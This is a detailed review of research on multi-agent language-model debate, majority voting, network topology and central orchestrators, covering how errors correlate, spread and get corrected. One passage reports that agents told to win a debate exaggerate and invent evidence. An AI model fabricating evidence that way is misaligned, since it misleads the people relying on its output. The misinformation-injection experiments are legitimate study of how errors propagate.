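The requirement of 16 neighbours assumes that agents make independent errors, an assumption Niu and colleagues list among the limitations of their work. It is usually false for copies of one model. Separate samples vary at random, but the chance of a right answer depends heavily on the question, and the same questions are hard for all the copies.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 60% of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 65%, as in the example. A vote among 17 copies would be right on almost all of the easier questions and almost none of the harder ones, for an overall accuracy of about 60%. Seeing more opinions would therefore make each agent slightly less accurate than if it had trusted its own answer.

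Measured errors are strongly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate rough quantities. Over four datasets, the correlation between the errors of two samples was 0.73 to 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Mixing models therefore makes errors less correlated, but not independent.

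A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of votes. If k voters have an average correlation of ρ (rho) between their errors, together they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which reports lessons from a mathematics contest for AI systems, applies this to repeated attempts by one model. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes. Assigning different reasoning strategies to the attempts looked like a natural remedy and failed.

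Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

With Kohli's correlation, the 17 opinions in Niu and colleagues' example would be worth 2.3 independent votes, and all 32 agents only 2.4. For the whole network to be worth 17 independent voters, the correlation would have to be below about 0.03. The formula is only a rough guide to majority accuracy, but the gap is so large that the minimum of 16 neighbours has little practical meaning for copies of one model, and it may be that no number of neighbours reaches the target.

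Communication then removes much of the agents' initial independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three fully connected copies of the same model, testing three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. In the control condition, the same agents revised their answers equally often without seeing one another's. On questions where the first answers had differed, three debaters were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after twelve updates, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for agents that revised alone.

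In shorter debates with three updates, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control, depending on the model. When the first answers split two to one and the group later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Further updates therefore don't add the fresh opinions needed to meet the reliability requirement. An agent that hears the same answer from five neighbours at the third update may be hearing one or two original opinions several times.

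A mistake that a model is prone to make is likely to appear in several copies at once, and the remaining copies may be unusually likely to adopt it. Experiments that plant an arbitrary error in one agent could therefore underestimate how easily the model's typical errors spread.

### One wrong peer or several

The formula for R also assumes that every exposure carries the same risk, so a lone wrong peer has some chance of converting each reader. But some experiments suggest that readers respond little until several peers agree. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026) tested groups of agents on medical questions. Agents adopted an arbitrary wrong answer in none of 20 cases when a single peer gave it, and in 15 of 40 when two peers did.

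Twenty cases are too few to rule out a small effect. The true adoption rate with one peer could be as high as 14%. But even at that rate, two independent exposures would produce adoption in about 26% of cases, less than the 37.5% observed.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told an agent that between zero and ten of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. For two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, staying low when only a few peers had accepted the claim and rising steeply around a threshold. The threshold depended on the claim and its source. Qwen had a 50% chance of accepting a plausible claim when three expert peers had accepted it, but reaching the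 same chance took about nine unreliable peers.

The effect of a connection depends on whether agents respond to the number of peers who disagree with them or to their share. Suppose two of six agents hold the same wrong answer, the other four are right, and every agent reads all the others. Each right agent then reads two wrong answers and three right ones. If two wrong peers are enough to persuade an agent, all four can change their minds at the next update, but if it takes a majority of the peers an agent reads, none will.

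In a ring, an agent reads both wrong answers only if it sits between the two agents that hold them, which happens in 6 of the 15 possible placements. That agent sees only wrong answers and switches under either rule. Full connection is therefore much more dangerous than a ring if agents switch based on the number of wrong peers, but safer if they follow the majority.

Banerjee and Moghaddas can't separate these possibilities, because they told each agent that the remaining peers had not given an opinion. Li and colleagues' test with reference answers provides some evidence that agents follow the majority.

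The pattern of connections can matter even at a fixed density. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated 30 agents, using live LLM calls for their decisions. A claim of borderline plausibility reached 67% of the agents on average when an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of one another, but 43% when the connections were mostly random with the same average degree. Overlapping neighbourhoods let an agent hear the claim from several peers at once, which makes adoption much more likely when the threshold is steep. Two graphs with the same degrees can have exactly the same λ, so R would predict no difference between them.

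Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found another case in which a measure based on eigenvalues was misleading. Their agents, running Qwen2.5-7B, updated a set of values over twelve steps. A one-way chain has the lowest value on their version of the measure, yet it accumulated a total error of 2,094, compared with 1,241 for agents that reviewed one another's proposals and 1,184 for four agents reporting to a central judge. In the chain, each small error passed straight to the next agent, while the other arrangements combined several attempts at every step. Those arrangements also used more computation, and the task was a relay rather than a debate over a single question. Even so, the result shows that limiting the spread of errors helps little if nothing removes the errors each agent adds.

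### Corrections travel by the same routes

The most direct way to stop errors from spreading is to remove every connection and keep the majority among the first answers. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, calculated what this would have done in 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each debate had three fully connected copies of one model and three updates. In 253 debates, a correct majority became wrong. Keeping the first majority would have prevented 251 of these losses but discarded 804 corrections, or 3.2 for every loss prevented.

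Models that revise their answers equally often can still differ greatly in this balance. In debates among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and among copies of Llama-3.1-8B, agents revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Sonnet groups lost only 2.2%. A topology that increases the number of revisions could therefore help one model and hurt another.

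In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Becker, Wahle and colleagues compared the spread of true and false information more directly. They gave one or more of the three agents in a debate a passage supporting either the right answer or a wrong one. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, informing one agent correctly produced 48% to 81% of the gain from informing all three, while misinforming one produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from misinforming all three.

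The difference was smaller on a set of factual questions, where one model showed no difference. Part of the difference could also arise without persuasion, since uninformed agents are often right already and one more right answer can create a majority.

Becker and colleagues found that misinformed agents had more influence overall because they disagreed with their peers more often, not because they were unusually persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it switched to the peer's answer no more often if the peer was misinformed than if the peer was uninformed. Speaking order also mattered. The misinformed agent's answer won in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. This is another reason to be cautious about sequential experiments such as that of Shen and colleagues, where the topology also determines speaking order.

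Right answers do not always spread more readily than wrong ones. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases on MMLU-Pro in which an agent kept its answer after reconsidering alone and after seeing only its peers' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

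In a separate test in the same work, one peer presented the same wrong answer in different ways. Adding a plausible but wrong argument specific to the question raised adoption of the answer by 22.6 percentage points compared with giving the answer alone. Sending answers without reasoning would therefore slow the spread of some errors, but it would also reduce corrections, since 146 of these agents needed to read an argument before they changed to the right answer.

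## Debate compared with a vote taken before anyone talks

In 2025, Choi and colleagues compared three kinds of debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers and concluded that voting accounts for most of the benefit usually credited to debate. They also gave a mathematical reason why the exchange itself might add nothing. Later experiments cast doubt on how generally either result applies.

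### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or five of Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models from 2024. The tasks were arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects, two common-sense tests (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA) and a labelling task like those of Li and colleagues. The agents were fully connected, arranged in a ring, or centralised so that one agent combined the others' responses. Each debate ran for two, three or five updates.

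The table uses the scores after two updates because that number gave the best average for both full connection and the ring. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Task | Questions | Qwen: vote | Qwen: fully connected | Qwen: ring | Llama: vote | Llama: fully connected | Llama: ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
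| GSM8K | 300 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag | 300 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| Labelling | 300 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| Average of the seven | | 76.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

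Centralised debate did much worse, with best averages of 66.7% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama, below the 72.1% and 62.0% that a single agent averaged. The vote also needed only a third as many answers as a debate with two updates.

Stronger models narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best fully connected debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents and one update, debate and voting scored within one point of each other on all four tasks.

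### Where the vote's lead comes from

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two mathematical tasks. On the other five, fully connected debate won four and tied one, averaging 70.3% against the vote's 69.1%. It won by only three questions in medicine, two in formal logic, eight in CommonsenseQA and three in labelling. The formal logic win is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives the same debate 52.4%, which would make it a loss by two questions.

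The average also gives the 100 arithmetic questions as much weight as 300 questions from GSM8K. Counting every question equally shrinks Qwen's gap from 3.1 points to 1.4. Llama's gap stays at about 3.1 points, and with Llama, voting beat fully connected debate on five of the seven tasks. The Llama result is therefore better evidence that exchange between agents can do harm across a range of subjects.

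On arithmetic, one Qwen agent working alone was right 81.4% of the time and the vote before debate reached 99%, but after two updates the group was right only 76% of the time. Choi and colleagues do not explain this fall. The average individual agent was right only 49% of the time after the updates, so many of the wrong answers must have been scattered or unreadable, which is not the pattern we would expect if the five agents had talked one another into the same mistake.

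Formatting is one possible explanation, because they found that the way an agent's final answer is extracted can reverse the ranking. When they told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. With Du and colleagues' extraction rules, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from agents making their answers easier to extract after seeing how other agents presented theirs.

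Neither debate topology was clearly better. With both models, the ring beat full connection on arithmetic and GSM8K but lost on formal logic, by ten questions for Qwen and seven for Llama. On average, the ring was half a point behind for Qwen and 0.6 points ahead for Llama.

### Why average belief stays put

Choi and colleagues explain the vote's strength with a model in which agents do nothing but count. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. It gives each answer with a probability equal to its belief. At an update it adds one to the count of every answer it reads. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding to them is an application of Bayes' rule.)

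Suppose a question has two possible answers, and every agent starts with a count of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. An agent with two neighbours can expect to read 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 right answers, and its total count rises from 5 to 7. Its expected new belief is

(3 + 1.2)/7 = 0.6.

With four neighbours, it expects 2.4 right answers and a total of 9, which gives

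(3 + 2.4)/9 = 0.6.

The result is the same for any other number of neighbours. The answers an agent expects to read are in the same proportions as its current beliefs, so combining the two leaves those proportions unchanged. This also holds in the original version, where an agent counts its own last answer too.

The agent's belief does change in individual debates. With two neighbours, it rises to 0.71 if both are right (36% of the time), slips to 0.57 if one is right (48%), and falls to 0.43 if neither is (16%). These outcomes average 0.6. With four neighbours, the belief can range from 0.33 to 0.78, and its standard deviation is slightly larger, at 0.109 instead of 0.099. In this model, density changes the spread of beliefs but not their average.

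A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi and colleagues prove that each agent's belief is a martingale when identical agents are fully connected, when agents are isolated, or when identical agents form separate, fully connected groups.

They also show that a line or a ring can break the condition their proof uses. If four agents form a ring, each with a belief of 1/2 in the right answer and a total count of 2, and only one answers correctly, the update gives that agent and its two neighbours a belief of 2/5 and the fourth agent a belief of 1/5. The fourth agent's neighbours are now more confident in the right answer than it is, so its belief should rise at the next step.

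This exception matters less than it seems, because nobody knows before the debate which agent will be lucky. If all agents start with an expected belief of 0.6, each one's expected belief after an update is a weighted average of values that are all 0.6, whatever the graph. The average belief over many debates therefore stays at 0.6 in a ring, a chain or a hub as well.

### From beliefs to votes

The group's accuracy can change even when its average belief stays constant, because the group answers by voting. For example, suppose five agents each start with a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer and count their own answers along with those they read. A vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. A vote after one update is right 67.5% of the time in a ring and 66.7% under full connection.

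The loss comes from chance variation in the first answers. Fully connected agents all read the same five answers, so a set that happens to be poor pulls them all in the same direction. Agents in a ring read partly different sets, so some of the chance errors cancel out.

The same scatter helps on questions that agents usually get wrong. If beliefs start at 0.4, the vote is right 31.7% of the time before any exchange, 32.5% after one update in a ring and 33.3% after one update under full connection. The counting model therefore predicts that debate slightly lowers accuracy on easier questions and slightly raises it on harder ones, and that both effects are larger under full connection.

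There is some sign of this in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reran the comparison with five copies of the same two models. Ordinary debate lost to the vote on most tasks but won with both models on formal logic and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where single agents scored below 30%. The margins were only 0.4 to 2.6 points, and better arguments could produce the same pattern if they matter most on hard questions.

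The separate theorem that Choi and colleagues prove about voting is of little use for groups this small. It guarantees that a vote becomes more reliable as agents are added, provided the right answer is the most likely one. But it applies only when the number of agents exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the next most likely. In the example above, K is 2 and Δ is 0.2, so the guarantee starts beyond 50 agents.

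### Do real agents behave like counters?

Choi and colleagues tested the martingale prediction by plotting the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds of fully connected debate. They describe the lines as essentially flat, and most are. Qwen's accuracy in professional medicine stayed at 80% throughout, but its accuracy in formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

The plots also appear to omit the most important step, the change from the agents' initial answers to their first update, because they begin at round 1, which in the paper's notation is the first update. Qwen's average in that round was 54.0% on arithmetic, compared with 81.4% for agents working alone, and 77.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1%. If the numbering is consistent, Qwen lost 27 points on arithmetic in a single update, a drop that a fair game would not produce, and then stayed roughly level.

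A more direct test used agents connected in rings to answer formal logic questions. Choi and colleagues ran the next update five times from the same set of answers and compared the average accuracy before and after. Across six comparisons, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.3, with five gains. This is close to a martingale, but the evidence comes from one benchmark, which was hard for the models.

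The counting model leaves out most of what people hope debate will do. Its agents give a sound proof and a lucky guess the same weight. They all have equal skill, so there is no expert to follow, and they can't check an answer by substituting it back into the equation. Zhu and colleagues add that the model ignores the order in which an agent reads its peers' answers, and that a real agent may improve its answer just by thinking again.

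Theorists have shown that any of several additions to the model breaks the martingale. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives each agent a private critique of what it has read, which is added to the counts along with its peers' answers. If training makes the critique favour the truth on average, belief in the right answer tends to rise. Yoa and colleagues contrast the martingale with a theory published by Hu and colleagues in 2025, in which one response that strongly reflects the right idea raises the expected accuracy of the next round. The theories are compatible because the martingale theorem assumes that agents cannot tell good answers from bad, while the other two assume that they can.

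Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for confidence. It applies when agents report how sure they are, confident answers are right more often, and the agents reading them give confident answers more weight. In the earlier example with four neighbours, if each right answer counts 1.5 and each wrong one 1, expected belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.64 in one update. The advantage disappears if agents are as confident when wrong as when right.

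### Tilting the game

Choi and colleagues tried to create such a drift. In their most powerful variant, once an agent gave the right answer, it kept that answer for the rest of the debate. Fully connected Qwen agents then averaged 82.9% after five updates, six points above the vote. No real debate can use this variant, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance, but it shows how much accuracy is available if agents never abandon a correct answer.

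Two practical variants used the majority answer in place of the correct one. In the first, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. In the second, each agent adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability and otherwise responded as usual. The second variant raised the average of a fully connected debate with two updates from 73.3% to 76.3%, and the first did about as well.

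Neither average reached the plain vote's 76.9%. Most of the improvement came on the two tasks where ordinary debate had made results worse, with arithmetic rising from 76% to 92% and GSM8K from 88.7% to about 93%. These rules mainly stop agents from abandoning a good first vote, so someone who trusts the majority enough to use them could take the vote and skip the debate.

Zhu and colleagues made two changes to debate that, when combined, beat the vote for both Qwen and Llama in all eight comparisons. First, they generated ten initial answers instead of five and chose the five that included the most distinct answers to start the debate. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train agents to report well-calibrated confidence and to use the confidence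 other agents reported.

It is harder to attribute the result to the exchange itself. The debate could draw on twice as many first answers as it had agents, and its agents had received extra training, partly on questions from the same benchmarks. The published results include no vote among the retrained agents. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debating was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. These correlations were statistically significant over more than 26,000 cases, but variety explained less than 1% of the variation in gain.

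### Experiments in which talking helps

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the martingale as one end of a range. Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as the counting model predicts and gained nothing from debate. Under the same procedure, the newer Qwen3-4B gained over the vote and kept the gain from round to round. Plain debate among four agents also beat a vote on 20 samples, by 3.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.9 for OLMo-3-7B, although most of Qwen3-4B's lead came from one subject with 60 questions.

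They split the net gain from debate into parts. The first answers to a question may contain the right answer even though the vote misses it. Call the share of such questions H, and let R be the fraction of them that debate recovers. Let V be the share of questions that the vote gets right and L the fraction of those that debate spoils. Finally, let M be the share on which nobody starts with the right answer and I the fraction of those that debate nevertheless solves. Then

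gain over the vote = H × R + M × I − V × L.

For example, if H is 12% and debate recovers half of those questions, it gains 6 points. If the vote was right on 72% of questions and debate spoils one in twenty of those answers, it loses 3.6 points. The net gain is 2.4 points if no new right answers emerge. By this formula, debate does badly on easy tasks because V is large and H is small. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote left only one question in a hundred for debate to recover and 99 that it could spoil.

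Across 20 combinations of benchmark and agents, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between H and the final gain. However, a large H does not guarantee a gain. With OLMo on competition mathematics, the right answer was available but outvoted on 3 to 6% of questions, and debate still lowered accuracy.

They also tested whether agents respond to reasoning as well as to the number of agents giving each answer. They took correct and incorrect arguments from earlier debates, removed every statement of the answer, matched the arguments in length and showed them to an agent. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the agent favoured the right answer more after reading the correct argument than after reading the incorrect one, which would not happen if it only counted answers. The smallest average difference was equivalent to multiplying the odds on the right answer by about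 seven.

Logic puzzles have produced the largest reported gains. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, asked teams of agents to work out which characters in a puzzle always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and revised their view of that character before moving on. On four-character puzzles, the share solved rose from 17.3% in the initial vote to 69.3% after debate. On eight-character puzzles, it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

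These puzzle experiments include two of the factors missing from the counting model. An agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements, and many of the teams mixed strong and weak models. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, also broke ties in the final vote. Tie-breaking could account for part of the group's gain, but not for the improvement in individual agents, whose accuracy on the smallest puzzles rose from 35.3% to 77.1%.

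The experiment has no condition in which agents work through the characters one by one without reading each other's messages, so working step by step may have helped even without discussion. Batra and colleagues included a control in which agents revised alone, and they found only limited gains in accuracy from debate.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the agents' instructions. Agents that are told to win exaggerate and invent evidence, while agents that seek consensus drop informative disagreements. They instead ask each of two different models to supply evidence the other has missed. They check quotations automatically and leave the decision to a judge. The models debate only if their first answers differ.

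The task was to find errors in responses written by GPT-4. The score, out of 100, gives more weight to catching real errors than to avoiding false alarms. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, the collaborative debate averaged 83.5, the consensus-seeking debate 82.1 and the competitive debate 62.1. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. The collaborative debate also did better than a vote with up to 28 model calls.

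But when GPT-4o-mini was paired with a much weaker model, the collaborative score fell to 79.4, below GPT-4o-mini's score alone. The method did not improve accuracy on GSM8K, where two smaller models already scored around 90%. Debate seems to need models of similar strength with different knowledge, and a task on which they still make mistakes. Five copies of one small model answering arithmetic questions meet none of these conditions.

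### Talking uses up disagreement

Even when debate improves the vote, it reduces the variety of the agents' answers. Zhao and colleagues tested four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B on 300 general-knowledge questions. Before the exchange, the vote was right on 217 questions, and at least one agent was right on 252. After five updates, both figures were 229. The vote had gained 12 questions, but there were none left on which a minority had the right answer and the vote was wrong.

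Whether that is a good trade depends on how the answers are used. In a vote, a right answer held by only one agent doesn't affect the result unless that agent persuades others, so losing it does no further harm. If a program or a person can reliably recognise a right answer, all 252 questions could have been answered correctly from what the agents had before the debate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports a related problem in panels of AI judges, where one round of debate removed the disagreement that a later check would have needed.

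Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, studied tasks where such a program exists. They gave teams 11 optimisation problems, such as packing circles or planning a short route, and scored each solution automatically. Some teams ran copies of one model, and others combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the three models was best on at least one problem.

After agents read one another's complete solutions, their solutions became more alike within one round. The average distance between them fell by about 27%, from 0.315 to 0.229. Compared with generating solutions independently, debate raised the average score of single-model teams by 0.012 but lowered that of mixed teams by 0.078. Two other methods in which agents read full solutions also raised scores for single-model teams and lowered them for mixed teams.

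When the models worked separately and another model then combined their proposals, both kinds of team improved slightly. On most problems the combining model mostly copied the best proposal, so it did little more than select one. No multi-agent method beat the best single-agent method on average.

Reading each other's solutions can hurt a mixed team more than a team of identical models, because the mixed team's independent work already provides a wide range of candidates from which to pick the best. Copies of one model tend to start with similar solutions, so reading each other's does them little harm. Mixing models is the usual advice for improving debate, but exchanging full solutions can remove the variety that different models bring before the team has used it.

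Debate helped when an agent could easily see what was wrong with a solution. In one problem, a set of items had to stay within a weight limit, and a critic could suggest removing one. Mixed teams that debated produced valid solutions in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for single-model teams. In another problem, the solution could not contain any three evenly spaced numbers, which are hard to spot in a long list. The mixed teams produced valid solutions in 0 of 10 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for single-model teams.

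These results come from few runs, mostly five per condition. Much of the measured benefit of mixing models came from one mathematical problem, and without it the benefit fell from 0.188 to 0.014. Optimisation also differs from answering a question with one right answer, because agents can be partly right and keep improving.

The puzzle experiments suggest that weaker agents suffer most when variety disappears. Wu and colleagues found that agents who started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash still reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of the teams, so debate gave it nearly the same result as a majority vote.

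## Groups run through a central agent

A central agent reads what every other member of its group produces, so it can catch a mistake before the rest see it. But the others depend on what it sends back, so its own mistakes can reach all of them in one step. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a survey of medical systems, notes that a central controller keeps results consistent and gives people a clear place to intervene, but can also become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) warns that these risks may appear as the number of agents grows. A central agent may also make an overseer's work easier because its messages summarize what the system has done so far, as *InconLens* (2026) points out.

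Hubs look best in experiments where they check and combine other agents' work, and worst in experiments that track how a mistake spreads through the group. But the hub's role also differs between experiments. In some, the hub assigns the work and makes the final decision, while in others every agent answers the same question and the hub gets one vote like the rest. Motger and colleagues also count M-MAD as a hub design, although in M-MAD, several groups debate separately and a judge merges their results.

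### A coordinator for tasks with several parts

The largest comparison comes from Kim and colleagues, who posted it in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With five architectures and six benchmarks, and one model missing from two of the benchmarks, this made 260 configurations. The architectures were:

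- a single agent working alone;
- three independent agents, whose outputs a program joined together without comparing them or taking a vote;
- three decentralised agents, who debated for three rounds and all read one another;
- a centralised group, in which an orchestrator divided the task among three sub-agents and checked and combined their work over up to five rounds;
- a hybrid, which added some direct messages between the sub-agents.

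Unlike the questions in most debate experiments, these tasks required agents to take an action, see the result and then decide what to do next. Agents had to find information across many web pages, do the work of a junior financial analyst, craft objects in the game Minecraft, use office software, repair real computer programs or operate a computer through typed commands. They had to look for much of the information they needed, so two agents could end up knowing different facts. In a debate about a math problem, every agent has all the information it needs from the start, and the agents differ only in how they reason.

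The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed on five of the benchmarks. The first three figures for independent agents are approximate because they come from rounded percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | 55 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 56 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 31.8 | 21 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
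| PlanCraft (Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Average of the five | 47.7 | 39 | 48.9 | 47.2 |

Kim and colleagues summarise the range as +80.8% to −70.0%, measured as percentage changes from the single agent's score. The hub produced the 80.8% gain on financial analysis, raising the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. The 70.0% loss came from the independent agents in Minecraft. The hub also did worst in Minecraft, where it scored half as much as the single agent.

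Logs from these two benchmarks may explain why the results differ so much. In one financial task, the orchestrator had one sub-agent read the news about a merger, another search official filings and a third assess the effect on operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and covered less material. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. The orchestrator assigned one sub-agent to the recipe, which any agent could look up instantly, and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third sub-agent did necessary work, and the group spent much of its budget on messages.

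On web browsing, decentralised groups beat the single agent by a relative 9.2%, or about three points, while centralised groups gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the value of exploring in parallel when no agent knows where the answer is. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a single agent completed 34.4% of the command-line tasks and a centralised group only 27.8%. On both Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, each pairing of model and architecture attempted just 20 tasks, so its score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

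The groups probably did not have equal computation. Kim and colleagues say that all the systems had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but they report that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a centralised group. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, the group must have used about three times as many tokens. The step limits were also unequal. A single agent could take 10 steps, three debaters 27 between them, and the hub's three sub-agents 45. The centralised group's near tie with a single agent is therefore less impressive than it looks.

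### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that, relative to a single agent, independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised agents by 7.8, hybrid groups by 5.1 and centralised groups by 4.4. They attribute the low figure for centralised groups to the central agent's position, which lets it check every sub-agent's work before that work can affect the result.

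These factors estimate how much extra work arises when coordination between agents goes wrong, based on an analysis of the tokens in execution logs. They don't compare failure rates, since a single agent already fails about half the time and no system could fail 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues define a second measure for failed tasks, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Using the averages in the table, this ratio is 1.17 for independent agents, 1.01 for the hub and 0.98 for decentralised debate. The hub contained errors better than debate did, according to the logs, but it completed slightly fewer tasks.

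We can also infer little about ordinary voting from the figure of 17.2. The independent agents never read one another's work, so they could not mislead one another, but nothing removed their mistakes from the joined output. A majority vote would have removed some. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 therefore shows that some kind of check helps, but not that a hub checks better than a vote.

A breakdown by type of error gives more direct evidence that the hub works as a checkpoint. Single agents contradicted themselves at rates of 12.3% to 18.7%, compared with 16.8% for independent agents, 11.5% for decentralised agents, which debate, and 9.1% for centralised agents, which work through an orchestrator. Single agents failed to use information established earlier at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for decentralised ones and 8.3% for centralised ones. The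 orchestrator did better than debate on both types of error, although debate achieved most of the same reduction. Both had a numerical error rate of 18.3%.

Hybrid groups, which use both a hub and debate, didn't combine the strengths of the two. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid groups, compared with 1.8% under a hub and 3.2% in debate. Hybrid groups also made numerical errors more often than a single agent did.

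Kim and colleagues then tested whether error amplification predicts success after accounting for other features of the system. It doesn't by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools. This is weak evidence against the idea that errors matter, because each architecture has a single amplification factor that is used for every benchmark. The same is true of overhead, message frequency, duplicated work and efficiency. With only five architectures, a regression can't reliably separate the effects of these features.

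### When a single agent already does well

The same regression produced the finding for which the work is best known. Coordination stops paying once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. The threshold comes from two coefficients. In the fitted equation, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect falls to zero when P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the equation predicts that more agents will lower the score.

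The idea is reasonable, since a good agent leaves less for others to correct while coordination takes the same effort. But the threshold could be well below or well above 0.17, because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 260 results are also not independent, because results from the same benchmark resemble one another. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the p-value for the second coefficient rises from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call the effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient that remains significant after the correction is a different one, which shows only that groups tend to do well on tasks that a single agent also does well.

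A low single-agent score isn't enough to make a hub worthwhile either. Single agents scored 34.9% on Finance Agent and 34.4% on Terminal-Bench, but adding a hub raised the first score by 28 points and lowered the second by nearly seven. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems to matter at least as much as how hard it is.

The full equation has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of communication and error together add very little. The equation is better at ranking architectures, and it correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

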